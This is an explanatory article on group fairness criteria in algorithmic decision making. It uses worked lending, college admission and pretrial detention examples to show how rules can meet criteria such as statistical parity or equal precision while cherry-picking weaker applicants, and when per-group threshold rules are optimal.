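# Cherry-picking under fairness constraints: how a decision rule can meet a group fairness criterion and still be unfair

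## What does it mean for a decision rule to satisfy a group fairness constraint?

A group fairness constraint requires some statistic of a decision maker's choices, such as the share of applicants accepted, to be equal across groups that differ in sex, race, age or a similar trait. A lender or a university can meet such a constraint by deliberately accepting weaker applicants from a group and rejecting stronger ones from the same group until the statistics match. Researchers in fair machine learning call this cherry-picking. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) raised the underlying worry with examples in which acceptance rates match across groups while the outcome is "blatantly unfair" to individuals. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) points out that people in this field often call a model fair when it satisfies the chosen constraint, which does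 not make it fair in the broader ethical sense.

### A lending example

Suppose a bank has 200 loan applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. For each applicant, the bank has a score p, the probability that the person will repay given what the bank knows about them. The numbers below are invented.

| Score p | Group A: applicants (of whom would repay) | Group B: applicants (of whom would repay) |
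|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 (36) | 10 (9) |
| 0.6 | 35 (21) | 40 (24) |
| 0.2 | 5 (1) | 20 (4) |
| 0.1 | 20 (2) | 30 (3) |
| All | 100 (60) | 100 (40) |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome sought, which here is repayment. The base rate is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The scores are also calibrated within each group, meaning that among members with a score of p, a share p would repay. For example, 36 of the 40 people in group A with a score of 0.9 would repay, as would 9 of the 10 people in group B with that score.

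A score can be calibrated even if it ignores relevant information. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. Most of the theory of optimal fair rules avoids this problem by assuming that p is the true probability given everything the bank can observe.

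To get from a score to a yes or a no, the bank needs a decision rule. The usual kind is a threshold rule, which accepts everyone in a group whose score is above a cut-off and refuses everyone below it. Let the bank use a cut-off of 0.3 for both groups. (The number comes from the bank's profits and losses, as shown further on.) Each applicant then falls into one of four classes:

- true positives (TP) get a loan and repay it: 57 in group A, 33 in group B;
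- false positives (FP) get a loan and default: 18 in group A, 17 in group B;
- false negatives (FN) get no loan but would have repaid: 3 in group A, 7 in group B;
- true negatives (TN) get no loan and would have defaulted: 22 in group A, 43 in group B.

A real bank never observes the last two classes, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, consider this a practical argument for criteria that use only accepted applicants. The example uses calibrated scores to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

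### The criteria

The usual group fairness criteria all require some ratio of these four counts to be the same in every group. In the table, D = 1 means the bank accepts the applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant repays. The last two columns give the values under the common cut-off of 0.3.

| Criterion | Statistic that must be equal | Formula within each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
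| Statistical parity | Acceptance rate | P(D = 1) = (TP + FP) / everyone | 75/100 = 0.75 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) = TP / (TP + FN) | 57/60 = 0.95 | 33/40 = 0.825 |
| Equal false positive rates | False positive rate | P(D = 1 given Y = 0) = FP / (FP + TN) | 18/40 = 0.45 | 17/60 = 0.28 |
| Equalised odds | True and false positive rates | Both of the two formulas above | 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.825 and 0.28 |
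| Equal precision | Precision | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) = TP / (TP + FP) | 57/75 = 0.76 | 33/50 = 0.66 |
| Equal false omission rates | False omission rate | P(Y = 1 given D = 0) = FN / (FN + TN) | 3/25 = 0.12 | 7/50 = 0.14 |
| Sufficiency | Precision and false omission rate | Both of the two formulas above | 0.76 and 0.12 | 0.66 and 0.14 |

The bank treats two people with the same score identically, whatever their group, and still fails every test in the table.

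Statistical parity does not depend on who repays, so a bank that accepted exactly the people who will repay, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, would violate it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and also objected that a lender can satisfy statistical parity by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. They noted that this can happen unintentionally, since a lender with little data on a group may be bad at telling which of its members are qualified. They proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity instead, both of which a perfect predictor satisfies.

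True and false positive rates compare how the bank treats people from different groups who would act the same way, while precision and the false omission rate compare how people turn out when the bank has made the same decision about them. This difference was central to the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a tool that gives American judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labelled high risk. This is a gap in false positive rates, where "positive" means a new offence. According to Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, the developer, Northpointe, replied that the right test was to compare precision and false omission rates, and that its tool equalised both.

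Both sides could be right about the numbers, because a rule generally cannot satisfy both equalised odds and equal precision when base rates differ. For a group with base rate b, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR, precision equals TPR·b / (TPR·b + FPR·(1 − b)). Equal error rates and unequal base rates therefore give unequal precision, except in extreme cases such as a rule that never accepts a defaulter. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) examined seven common criteria and found that at most three can hold at once without making the rule trivial.

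### Calibrated scores and equal precision

Calibration concerns everyone with a particular score, while equal precision concerns everyone above the cut-off, a pool that mixes several scores. The literature sometimes merges the two. For instance, Defrance and De Bie report Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as a claim that the scores were calibrated, while Baumann and colleagues report it as a claim about precision and false omission rates.

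The lending example shows that scores can be calibrated while precision differs between groups. When scores are calibrated, a group's precision is the average score of the people accepted from it. Of group A's 75 borrowers, 40 have a score of 0.9 and 35 have 0.6, so the average is 0.76. Of group B's 50 borrowers, only 10 have a score of 0.9 and the other 40 have 0.6, so the average is 0.66. Each score means the same thing in both groups, but the groups differ in how many people have each score, which calibration does not restrict.

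Garg and colleagues give an example in which a small change in the cut-off determines whether two groups have equal acceptance rates or equal precision. Each group has 100 people with calibrated scores of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 (calibrated in a looser sense, in which each score need only correspond to the same repayment rate in both groups). A cut-off of 0.49 accepts 60 people from each group. In the first group, 20 of them score 0.5 and 40 score 0.75, and 40 repay. In the second, 40 score 0.5 and 20 score 0.75, and 35 repay. Precision is therefore 0.67 in the first group and 0.58 in the second. A cut-off of 0.55 accepts only the people who score 0.75, so precision is 0.75 in both groups, but the acceptance rates are 40 and 20 per cent.

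Equal precision does not imply calibration either. In *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) construct a hiring example with eight women and eight men in which a cut-off of 0.6 gives a precision of 0.6 for both sexes. But at a score of 0.7, half the women and none of the men are qualified, and at 0.8, half the women and all the men are. Precision pools all the candidates above the cut-off, so the errors at these two scores cancel out.

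Benger and Ligett (2026) explain in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* which fairness criteria carry over from a score to decisions made by applying a cut-off to it. If a score is statistically independent of group membership, so is any decision that depends only on the score, which means that statistical parity carries over. Equalised odds carries over for the same reason, since it requires this independence among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency does not carry over, because even when the score is the true probability of the outcome, using the same cut-off for every group generally produces decisions that violate it.

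Garg and colleagues use "predictive parity" for equal precision alone, while Benger and Ligett use it for equal precision and equal false omission rates together, and some authors have used it for calibration. If a score can take only two values, it is already a decision, and calibration then amounts to sufficiency. Defrance and De Bie treat equal precision as the yes-or-no equivalent of calibration, but this leaves out equal false omission rates, the half of sufficiency that concerns refused applicants.

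### Fairness as constrained optimisation

Many decision rules satisfy any given fairness criterion, including useless ones. A bank that accepts every applicant, for example, has equal acceptance rates and equal error rates for both groups. The standard way to choose among the rules that satisfy a criterion is to express the decision maker's goal as a utility and pick the rule with the highest utility. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach for judges deciding whom to detain before trial, with public safety as the goal.

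For the bank, take the figures that Baumann and colleagues use in their simulations: a loan that the borrower repays earns 7, a default costs 3, and a refusal is worth nothing. The expected utility of accepting someone with score p is

7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3 = 10(p − 0.3).

This is zero at p = 0.3, the break-even score, written t, at which accepting a person neither gains nor loses anything. If a success gains G and a failure loses L, then t = L / (G + L). The figures used here give a lower break-even score than a loan usually would, because, as Makhlouf and colleagues observe, the interest on a loan is usually small next to the sum the lender could lose. A bank that stood to gain 1 and lose 9 would break even only at 0.9.

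Corbett-Davies and colleagues write the same thing more compactly as "immediate utility", which is the probability that a person is accepted and has the outcome, minus a constant times the probability that the person is accepted. With the constant set at 0.3, this is the bank's expected profit per applicant divided by ten. In the pretrial setting, where "accepting" a defendant means detaining them, the constant is the number of violent crimes a detention must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. The utility is called "immediate" because the formula leaves out long-term effects, such as what a loan or a refusal does to a neighbourhood over ten years. The formula also assumes that the stakes are the same for every applicant.

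Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is to use a cut-off of 0.3 for everyone. Total utility is the sum of 10(p − 0.3) over everyone the bank accepts, and each person's term depends on nobody else. The bank therefore does best by accepting every applicant whose term is positive and refusing every applicant whose term is negative. The cut-off is the same for both groups because the formula does not include group membership. In the example, accepting an applicant at 0.9 adds 6 and accepting one at 0.6 adds 3, while accepting one at 0.2 or 0.1 subtracts 1 or 2. The rule yields 345 from group A and 180 from group B, or 525 in all. If the bank had only a fixed number of loans to give, it would still use one cut-off for everyone, because it would lend to the applicants with the highest scores first and stop when the loans ran out.

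With a fairness criterion added, the bank maximises the same sum subject to the required equality between groups. (A softer version, common in machine learning, allows a gap between the groups but subtracts a penalty that grows with it.) Under statistical parity, the bank must equalise the acceptance rates, which are now 75 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B. It could cut group A to 50 loans by dropping 25 applicants worth 3 each, which would lower the sum by 75. Or it could raise group B to 75 loans by adding the 20 applicants at 0.2 and five of those at 0.1, which would lower the sum by only 30. Mixing the two does not help, because dropping any applicant from group A lowers the sum more than adding any of these applicants from group B. The highest sum the bank can reach is therefore 495, which is 30 less than without the constraint.

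That calculation assumed that the bank would add the best of the applicants it had so far refused. Statistical parity does not require this, because it fixes the number of people accepted from group B at 75 but not which people they are. The bank could refuse all ten of the group's applicants with a score of 0.9, along with fifteen of those at 0.6, and lend to everyone else in the group. The acceptance rates would still be equal, but the bank would lose 5 on group B and its total would fall to 340. A bank that cares about its profits therefore has no reason under statistical parity to accept a person while refusing someone in the same group with a higher score. Baumann and colleagues found that it sometimes does have a reason when the constraint is equal precision.

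## What is cherry-picking, and how does it differ from giving groups different thresholds?

### The college example

Requiring equal precision can give a decision maker who cares little about a group a reason to choose badly among its members. Favier and Calders illustrate this with a story about a college that uses a model to predict which applicants will become good students and which will drop out. Among the students it admits, men drop out more often than women, so precision is lower for men. This suggests that the college holds women to a stricter standard than men. The law in the story requires similar precision for both.

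The college does not want to raise precision for men, because that would mean turning men away, including some who would do well, so it has to lower precision for women. The model's developer suggests a lower cut-off for women, which would give places to those who narrowly missed one. The staff object that they are overworked and every extra student adds to their load. They would rather admit a few women who are clearly going to drop out.

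In this invented example, 75 per cent of the men the college admits go on to graduate. Of the 100 women who apply, 40 have a score of 0.9, 40 have a score of 0.6, and 20 have a score of 0. At present the college admits only the women with a score of 0.9.

| | Women admitted | Of whom graduate | Precision | Refused women who would have graduated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 24 |
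| Developer's plan: lower the cut-off to 0.6 | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Staff's plan: add eight women with a score of 0 | 48 | 36 | 0.75 | 24 |

Both plans bring precision for women down to 0.75, the same as for men. The lower cut-off admits 40 more women, 24 of whom graduate. The staff's plan admits eight more women, all of whom drop out, and still rejects the 24 who would have graduated. The college in the story argues that it has given women an opportunity and is not to blame if they fail.

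### The definition

To define cherry-picking, Favier and Calders state what a rule must do to avoid it. Write p(x) for the score of person x and D(x) for the decision about x, which may involve chance. A rule does not cherry-pick if, for any two people x and x′ in the same group,

if p(x) < p(x′), then P(D(x′) = 0 given D(x) = 1) = 0.

The condition requires that whenever the rule accepts someone, it also accepts everyone in the same group who has a higher score. The staff's plan breaks this condition 320 times, because each of the eight women admitted with a score of 0 was chosen over each of the 40 women refused with a score of 0.6.

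Favier and Calders show that a rule avoids cherry-picking if and only if it uses a threshold in each group, where people exactly at the cut-off can be accepted or rejected. They also prove that one can always replace a rule that cherry-picks with one that has more true positives and more true negatives in the same group. In the college example, giving the eight places to women with a score of 0.6 would add 4.8 expected graduates. The college would also correctly refuse 4.8 more expected dropouts, because it would refuse eight certain dropouts and admit only 3.2 expected ones in their place. Someone who cherry-picks could therefore reduce both kinds of error, whereas decision makers often have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

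Baumann and colleagues call the opposite of cherry-picking within-group fairness. It requires that p_i > p_j for every accepted person i and every refused person j in the same group. Because the inequality is strict, a rule also fails if it accepts one person and refuses another in the same group with the same score. This makes no difference in their theory, which assumes that scores vary continuously, so ties hardly ever occur, but it matters when many people share a score. In the lending example, the bank reached statistical parity by lending to five of the 30 people in group B who had a score of 0.1. On the strict reading this is unfair, and so is every other way of making exactly 75 loans in that group. Favier and Calders consider a version of cherry-picking that includes ties, but point out that no one could guarantee avoiding it under every fairness measure.

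Baumann and colleagues add that a rule violates within-group fairness more when more pairs of people are out of order. In the extreme case, everyone the rule accepts in a group has a lower score than everyone it refuses in that group.

Neither definition mentions motive, but both depend on what information goes into the score. If a college knew nothing that distinguished one female applicant from another, all the women would have the same score, and choosing among them at random would only break ties. If the college had their school records but did not read them, the same random draw would be cherry-picking.

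### Why differences between groups do not count

Both definitions compare people only with others in their own group. When the bank in the lending example met statistical parity, it refused five people in group A with a score of 0.2 and lent to five people in group B with a score of 0.1. The bank used a lower threshold for group B, but it did not cherry-pick, because within each group it lent to the people with the highest scores.

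Favier and Calders exclude such cases because treating groups differently can be justified in ways that treating members of the same group differently cannot. For example, societal bias may have skewed one group's scores, or an affirmative action policy may call for different criteria.

Dwork and colleagues give two further reasons in their discussion of affirmative action. Comparisons between people in different groups may be less reliable than comparisons within a group. Measured merit may also not reflect potential that people could not develop because they had unequal access to resources. If so, it makes sense to treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as comparable to the strongest members of the other group, even when their records differ. They propose a scheme that imposes statistical parity and still requires similar people within each group to be treated similarly, but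 relaxes that requirement across groups.

These reasons do not justify rejecting the more qualified of two women and admitting the other. If a disadvantage lowers all women's scores by a similar amount, correcting for it raises all their scores and leaves their order unchanged. This argument is weaker if the disadvantage falls unevenly, for instance mainly on women from poor families, because the order within the group may then be wrong. But the remedy would be a more accurate score, and a college that admits women because it expects them to fail is not correcting for any disadvantage.

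### Three patterns

A decision maker can depart from score order within a group in several ways. Suppose the bank in the lending example wants to make 40 loans in group B, where 10 people have a score of 0.9, 40 have 0.6, 20 have 0.2 and 30 have 0.1. The table shows four ways of choosing the borrowers, with averages where the choice involves chance.

| How the bank chooses | Loans at 0.9 | Loans at 0.6 | Loans at 0.2 | Loans at 0.1 | Expected to repay |
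|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Reversed order | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Random choice from the whole group | 4 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Lottery in a middle band | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 23 |

In the extreme case, which Baumann and colleagues call an upper-bound threshold, the bank reverses the order, accepting people with scores below a cut-off and refusing those above it. If the bank chooses at random, it ignores the scores, so the share of borrowers who repay falls to the group's base rate of 0.4. If it holds a lottery only for a middle band, it accepts everyone with a score of 0.9, refuses everyone with a score of 0.1, and draws lots among the 60 people in between. Some people with a score of 0.2 then get loans while some with a score of 0.6 are refused.

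A plan can also mix these patterns. The college staff's plan keeps the best women, skips the middle of the list and takes a few from the bottom. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, describes someone who reverses the order of job applicants only between scores of 0.5 and 0.6, to move one applicant ahead of another.

All four rules in the table accept 40 per cent of the group, so a test for statistical parity cannot distinguish between them.

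### Where the idea comes from

Dwork and colleagues described this weakness of statistical parity in 2011, with three examples.

They call the first "reduced utility". In one group's culture, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance. In the rest of the population it is the other way round. An organisation that does not know this looks for talent among people with a background in economics. It hires from both groups at the same rate, but picks the less talented people from the first group. It means no harm, but makes this mistake because it ignores group membership.

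The "self-fulfilling prophecy" can be malicious or careless. In the malicious form, a business deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group so that their failures can justify discriminating against the group later. Dwork and colleagues call this senseless, since the business also harms itself, but statistical parity does not prevent it. In the careless form, a business picks members of the group at random and unintentionally gives the group a bad record. Dwork and colleagues also mention a variant that apparently occurs in hiring, where a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but takes less care to invite the best of them.

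In "subset targeting", an advertiser shows an advertisement to members of a protected group who are likely to want the product, and to people outside the group who are very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but most of those who click on it may belong to the protected group. Dwork and colleagues use this case to show that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets. The case also fits the definition of cherry-picking if the score is the probability of being interested, although the advertiser makes the bad choices outside the protected group.

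An appendix to the paper lists six discriminatory practices as a "catalog of evils". Four of them, including open discrimination and the refusal of services to certain neighbourhoods, work against a group as a whole and would usually lower its acceptance rate. The other two are the self-fulfilling prophecy and "reverse tokenism". In reverse tokenism, a bank rejects one outstanding applicant from the majority. When a minority applicant complains of discrimination, the bank can point to a more qualified person it also rejected.

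Later authors have given more attention to the careless form. Hardt (2016), in the blog post *Approaching fairness*, imagines a luxury hotel chain that sends a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to an equal share of black people who are less affluent and unlikely to visit. The chain could do this unintentionally if it had too little data on the minority, like the lender that Hardt and colleagues describe. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, adds that the problem can reinforce itself. If judges release more women than men before trial, they collect more data on how released women behave. A model trained on this data then predicts better for women and is worse at choosing which men to release, so released men end up with a worse record.

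Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, uses "cherry-picking" for cases in which a decision maker chooses members of a sensitive group at random, or maliciously to undermine the group. Fleisher credits the cases to Dwork and colleagues, who do not use the word, and gives the example of a college that vets majority applicants carefully and picks a proportionate number of minority applicants at random. Favier and Calders cite both of these papers for the term, along with *PreCoF* (2023) by Goethals, Martens and Calders, which uses explanations of a model's decisions to look for discrimination. Fleisher's paper is the earliest of the three to use the word, though others may have used it before.

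The name is a little misleading, since to cherry-pick usually means to choose only the best. The term also has other uses in AI research. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, it means selecting flattering explanations of what a model does.

Favier and Calders give another version of the random case in *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong* (2024). An employer has to hire equal numbers of men and women from a pool with as many women as men, and hires the five best men and five random women. If there are 50 women in the pool, there is a 58 per cent chance that none of the five best women is hired. Favier and Calders object that this is unfair to the better-qualified women, that it may confirm a prejudice against women at work, and that it discredits the idea of fairness.

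### Gaming other criteria

All of these examples concern statistical parity or something close to it, and critics have used them to argue for other criteria. Fleisher claims that the college's random choice would be compatible with various group fairness criteria, but the lending example shows that this depends on the criterion. Suppose the bank lends only to the 40 people in group A with a score of 0.9. It then accepts 40 per cent of the group and 60 per cent of those in it who would repay (36 of 60). If it picks 40 people at random from group B, the acceptance rates match, but the choice fails a test for equal opportunity because the bank accepts only 40 per cent of those who would repay (16 of 40).

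A bank that wanted to cheat could pass that test too. It could lend to all 40 people in group B with a score of 0.6 and refuse the group's ten best applicants, who have a score of 0.9. Of the 40 borrowers, 24 would repay, which is 60 per cent of everyone in the group who would repay. The bank would then satisfy both statistical parity and equal opportunity.

Equal precision is no harder to game, as the college example suggests. If the bank lent to everyone in group A, its precision there would be 0.6. The same 40 loans in group B would also give a precision of 0.6 (24 of 40).

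These criteria usually leave room for cherry-picking because none of them fixes both the number of people the bank accepts from a group, n, and the number of those expected to repay, s. When scores are calibrated, s is the sum of the accepted people's scores, and n and s together determine every statistic in the usual criteria. Once the bank has settled its decisions for group A, statistical parity fixes n for group B, equal opportunity fixes s, and equal precision fixes the ratio s/n. For a given n, a threshold rule produces the largest possible s, and a rule that cherry-picks always produces a smaller one.

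Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, found the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and of Hardt and colleagues against statistical parity "rather weak". Räz also said that sufficiency and equalised odds are open to the same kind of manipulation, which Räz calls gerrymandering. If so, the risk of manipulation is a poor reason to prefer those criteria to statistical parity. In the 2023 paper, Räz defines gerrymandering as a change to people's scores that leaves one measure of fairness unchanged but creates a gap between groups on another. The change is malignant if someone makes it to create that gap, and non-malignant if the gap is unintended.

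### Permitted, chosen or forced

The fairness constraint determines whether cherry-picking can arise without malicious intent. According to Favier and Calders, people commonly assume that it cannot. There are three separate questions to ask about each constraint.

A fairness constraint permits cherry-picking if at least one rule that satisfies the constraint also cherry-picks. The lending example shows that statistical parity, equal opportunity and equal precision all permit it. This matters when the decision maker is hostile or careless, but it does not show that other decision makers would cherry-pick.

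A decision maker who has no wish to harm anyone, and looks only for the rule with the highest utility that satisfies the constraint, can still end up cherry-picking, though not in every case. Suppose the bank that made 40 loans in group A has to meet equal opportunity in group B. Lending to the 40 people with a score of 0.6 earns it 120. Lending to the ten people with a score of 0.9 and 25 of those with 0.6 gives the same true positive rate and earns 135, so the bank has no reason to cherry-pick. The college may have one. If it must keep the 40 women it already admits and wants to add as few students as possible, no plan that equalises precision adds fewer than admitting eight women who will drop out.

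A fairness constraint forces cherry-picking if every useful rule that satisfies it cherry-picks. Suppose the bank keeps its 40 loans in group A and has to meet both statistical parity and equal opportunity. It must then accept 40 people from group B, of whom 24 are expected to repay. A threshold rule that accepts 40 people would find 27 who are expected to repay, which is more than equal opportunity allows, so the bank can comply only by choosing worse borrowers than the threshold rule would. Favier and Calders credit Hardt and colleagues' work on equalised odds with first showing that a fairness constraint can make cherry-picking necessary.

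## When can the best fair rule be had with a threshold for each group?

A decision maker who maximises utility never needs to cherry-pick to meet statistical parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates, because a threshold for each group does at least as well as any other rule that meets the constraint. The thresholds usually differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues derived them for equal opportunity in 2016. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that thresholds are optimal under statistical parity and equal false positive rates, and noted that earlier authors had proposed such rules without proving them optimal. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, extended the result to constraints that penalise a gap between groups rather than forbid it.

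Favier and Calders credit Corbett-Davies and colleagues with the result for equal opportunity as well. The 2017 theorem does not mention that criterion, but swapping the labels gives the result. In the pretrial setting, a false positive is a detained defendant who would not have offended. If judges detain the same share, in each group, of the defendants who would not have offended, they also release the same share. This is equal opportunity if release counts as acceptance and not offending is the outcome sought.

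These theorems compare thresholds with every possible rule, including rules that use everything in an applicant's file. Hardt and colleagues show why the best rule still needs only the person's score and group. Given any rule that uses the whole file, the bank can instead apply that rule to the file of a random person with the same score and group as the applicant. The bank then accepts the same share of people at each score as before, and people with the same score are equally likely to repay. The expected numbers of true and false positives in each group therefore stay the same, and so do the bank's profit and every fairness statistic built from them.

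### Proof by swapping applicants

Suppose the bank meets statistical parity but has accepted someone with a score of p₁ and refused someone in the same group with a higher score, p₂. If it swaps the two decisions, the number of loans in the group does not change, so the acceptance rates stay equal. Expected utility rises by (G + L)(p₂ − p₁), where G is the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. With the bank's figures this is 10(p₂ − p₁), so lending to someone at 0.9 instead of someone at 0.1 adds 8. The bank can keep swapping until no one refused has a higher score than anyone accepted in the same group, which gives a threshold rule.

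This works for any common acceptance rate, so the bank only has to choose the rate. In the lending example, the best rate is the 75 per cent found earlier.

Under equal opportunity, the bank has to keep s, the expected number of accepted people who repay, the same, so it cannot swap people one for one. Its profit is 10s − 3n, where n is the number of loans, so for a given s it earns the most by making the fewest loans. Three borrowers who each have a 0.2 probability of repaying provide 0.6 expected repayments, as does one borrower with a probability of 0.6. Replacing the three with the one leaves the true positive rate unchanged and adds 6 to the profit.

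Equal false positive rates fix the expected number of borrowers who default. Dropping one borrower with a 0.2 chance of repaying removes 0.8 expected defaults, so the lender can add two borrowers with a 0.6 chance, who bring 0.4 each. Expected repayments rise by 1 and profit by 7. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the same idea in their proof. Releasing low-risk defendants lowers the false positive rate more than detaining the same number of high-risk defendants raises it. A court that detains some low-risk defendants while releasing higher-risk ones could therefore swap them and detain more people at the same false positive rate. The whole increase would be in the expected number of detainees who would otherwise offend.

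The table gives the best rule for the lending example under each constraint. Fractions of a loan are averages, since the bank sometimes has to draw lots among people with the same score.

| Constraint | Loans in group A | Loans in group B | Common value | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 | – | 525 |
| Equal false positive rates | 75 | 62.5 | 0.45 | 512.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 72.5 | 70 | 0.925 | 497.5 |
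| Statistical parity | 75 | 75 | 0.75 | 495 |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid these lotteries by assuming that scores vary continuously. The optimal rule is then unique and leaves nothing to chance.

They also estimated the effects of group thresholds, using the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained their own model of the risk of violent crime and looked for the thresholds that best protected the public while detaining 30 per cent of defendants. A common threshold would detain 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Thresholds that equalised these rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9 per cent, and 17 per cent of those detained were low-risk defendants whom the common threshold would have released. For thresholds that equalised false positive rates, the figures were 7 and 14 per cent. These effects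 come from the difference between the groups' thresholds, since the rule still detains the defendants with the highest estimated risk within each race.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also studied conditional statistical parity, which requires equal detention rates across races among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions. The best rule then has a separate threshold for each combination of race and number of convictions. Two black defendants with different records can face different thresholds, so a judge may detain the lower-risk defendant and release the other. Favier and Calders list this criterion among those that never require cherry-picking, but that is true only if "the same group" means people of the same race with similar records.

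Later work often takes group thresholds for granted. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), for example, the decision maker's policy consists only of one threshold per group.

### A picture of all possible rules

Each of the three constraints needed a different kind of swap. Favier and Calders treat them together by plotting every possible rule for a group as a point on a plane, a picture they take from cake-cutting, the mathematics of dividing a resource. The horizontal coordinate, η, is the share of the whole group that the bank correctly refuses (TN / everyone), and the vertical coordinate, ρ, is the share it correctly accepts (TP / everyone). Points further right or higher up are better. For a group with base rate b, perfect decisions would lie at η = 1 − b and ρ = b, but a bank with uncertain scores cannot reach that point.

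For group B in the lending example, where b is 0.4, the threshold rules give these points:

| Whom the bank accepts in group B | η | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 0 |
| Scores of 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Scores of 0.6 and above | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Scores of 0.2 and above | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0.40 |

The possible rules fill a convex region. If the bank can reach two points, it can reach every point on the straight line between them by tossing a weighted coin to decide which of the two rules to apply.

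Threshold rules form the upper right edge of this region. Accepting one more person with score p adds p to the expected number of correct acceptances and takes 1 − p from the expected number of correct refusals. A bank that starts by refusing everyone and then accepts people in descending order of score gets the largest increase in ρ for each unit of η it gives up, so no other rule can reach a higher ρ at the same η. The edge is steep near the point where the bank accepts nobody and flattens as the scores of the remaining applicants fall.

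People with the same score give a straight segment of the edge. For example, the 40 people in group B who score 0.6 give the segment from (0.59, 0.09) to (0.43, 0.33). To reach a point partway along it, the bank has to accept some of these 40 people and refuse the others, either at random or by some criterion other than the score.

Reversed thresholds form the opposite edge, at the lower left, and other rules that cherry-pick lie between the two edges. A rule that gives 40 loans in group B at random is at (0.36, 0.16). The threshold rule for 40 loans is at (0.47, 0.27), so it makes more correct decisions of both kinds. For any rule that cherry-picks, there is another rule that is both higher and further to the right.

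The upper right edge contains the same information as the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off changes. The true positive rate is ρ/b, and the false positive rate is 1 − η/(1 − b). So if the scores are correct, rescaling both axes and flipping the picture from left to right turns the edge into the ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues use one ROC curve per group. For equal opportunity, they look for a point at the same height on each curve, and such points always exist when the curves are continuous.

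### A general condition

Favier and Calders use this picture to prove a more general result, their Theorem 7. They consider a decision maker who maximises

performance − |F(group A) − F(group B)|,

where F is the statistic to be equalised. Performance can be any smooth measure that never falls when η or ρ rises, such as accuracy, precision or the bank's utility. F must also vary smoothly with η and ρ. The theorem's condition is that

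(∂F/∂η) · (∂F/∂ρ) ≤ 0

at every point. In other words, F never rises with both kinds of correct decision at once, and never falls with both. If this holds, at least one optimal rule does not cherry-pick.

To see why, suppose an optimal rule cherry-picks in group B, so that its point lies away from the upper right edge. Consider the line through this point along which F stays constant. Because F does not rise with both η and ρ or fall with both, the line runs up and to the right, straight up, or straight to the right. The bank can move along it to the edge without changing the gap between the groups. Neither η nor ρ falls, so performance does not fall. At the edge, the bank has a threshold rule that is at least as good as the original. The same argument works when the law requires exact equality, since F stays constant. The full proof also covers points where F is flat and shows that the improvements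 lead to an optimal rule.

In Theorem 8, Favier and Calders then check the three criteria. The last column of the table shows where the slide ends in group B if the bank starts at (0.36, 0.16), the point it reaches by giving 40 loans at random.

| Criterion | F | ∂F/∂η | ∂F/∂ρ | Direction of the slide | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | ρ − η + 1 − b | −1 | 1 | Diagonally up and right | (0.47, 0.27) |
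| Equal opportunity | ρ/b | 0 | 1/b | Right | (0.54, 0.16) |
| Equal false positive rates | η/(1 − b) | 1/(1 − b) | 0 | Up | (0.36, 0.35) |

For equal false positive rates, F is the true negative rate, which is equal across groups exactly when the false positive rate is.

Precision is ρ/(ρ + 1 − b − η), which rises with both η and ρ, so it fails the condition. Precision is constant along lines that slope downwards to the right, and a bank that moves along one makes more correct decisions of one kind and fewer of the other. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a threshold for each group can give the best rule under equal precision.

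It also doesn't cover every criterion that compares how well off the groups are. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) measures fairness by the benefit people get from a decision, which may depend on their outcome. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and −1 to one who defaults. The average benefit in a group is then ρ + η − (1 − b), which again rises with both coordinates. Wilms and Heitz found that the best rule for criteria of this kind may use a reversed threshold.

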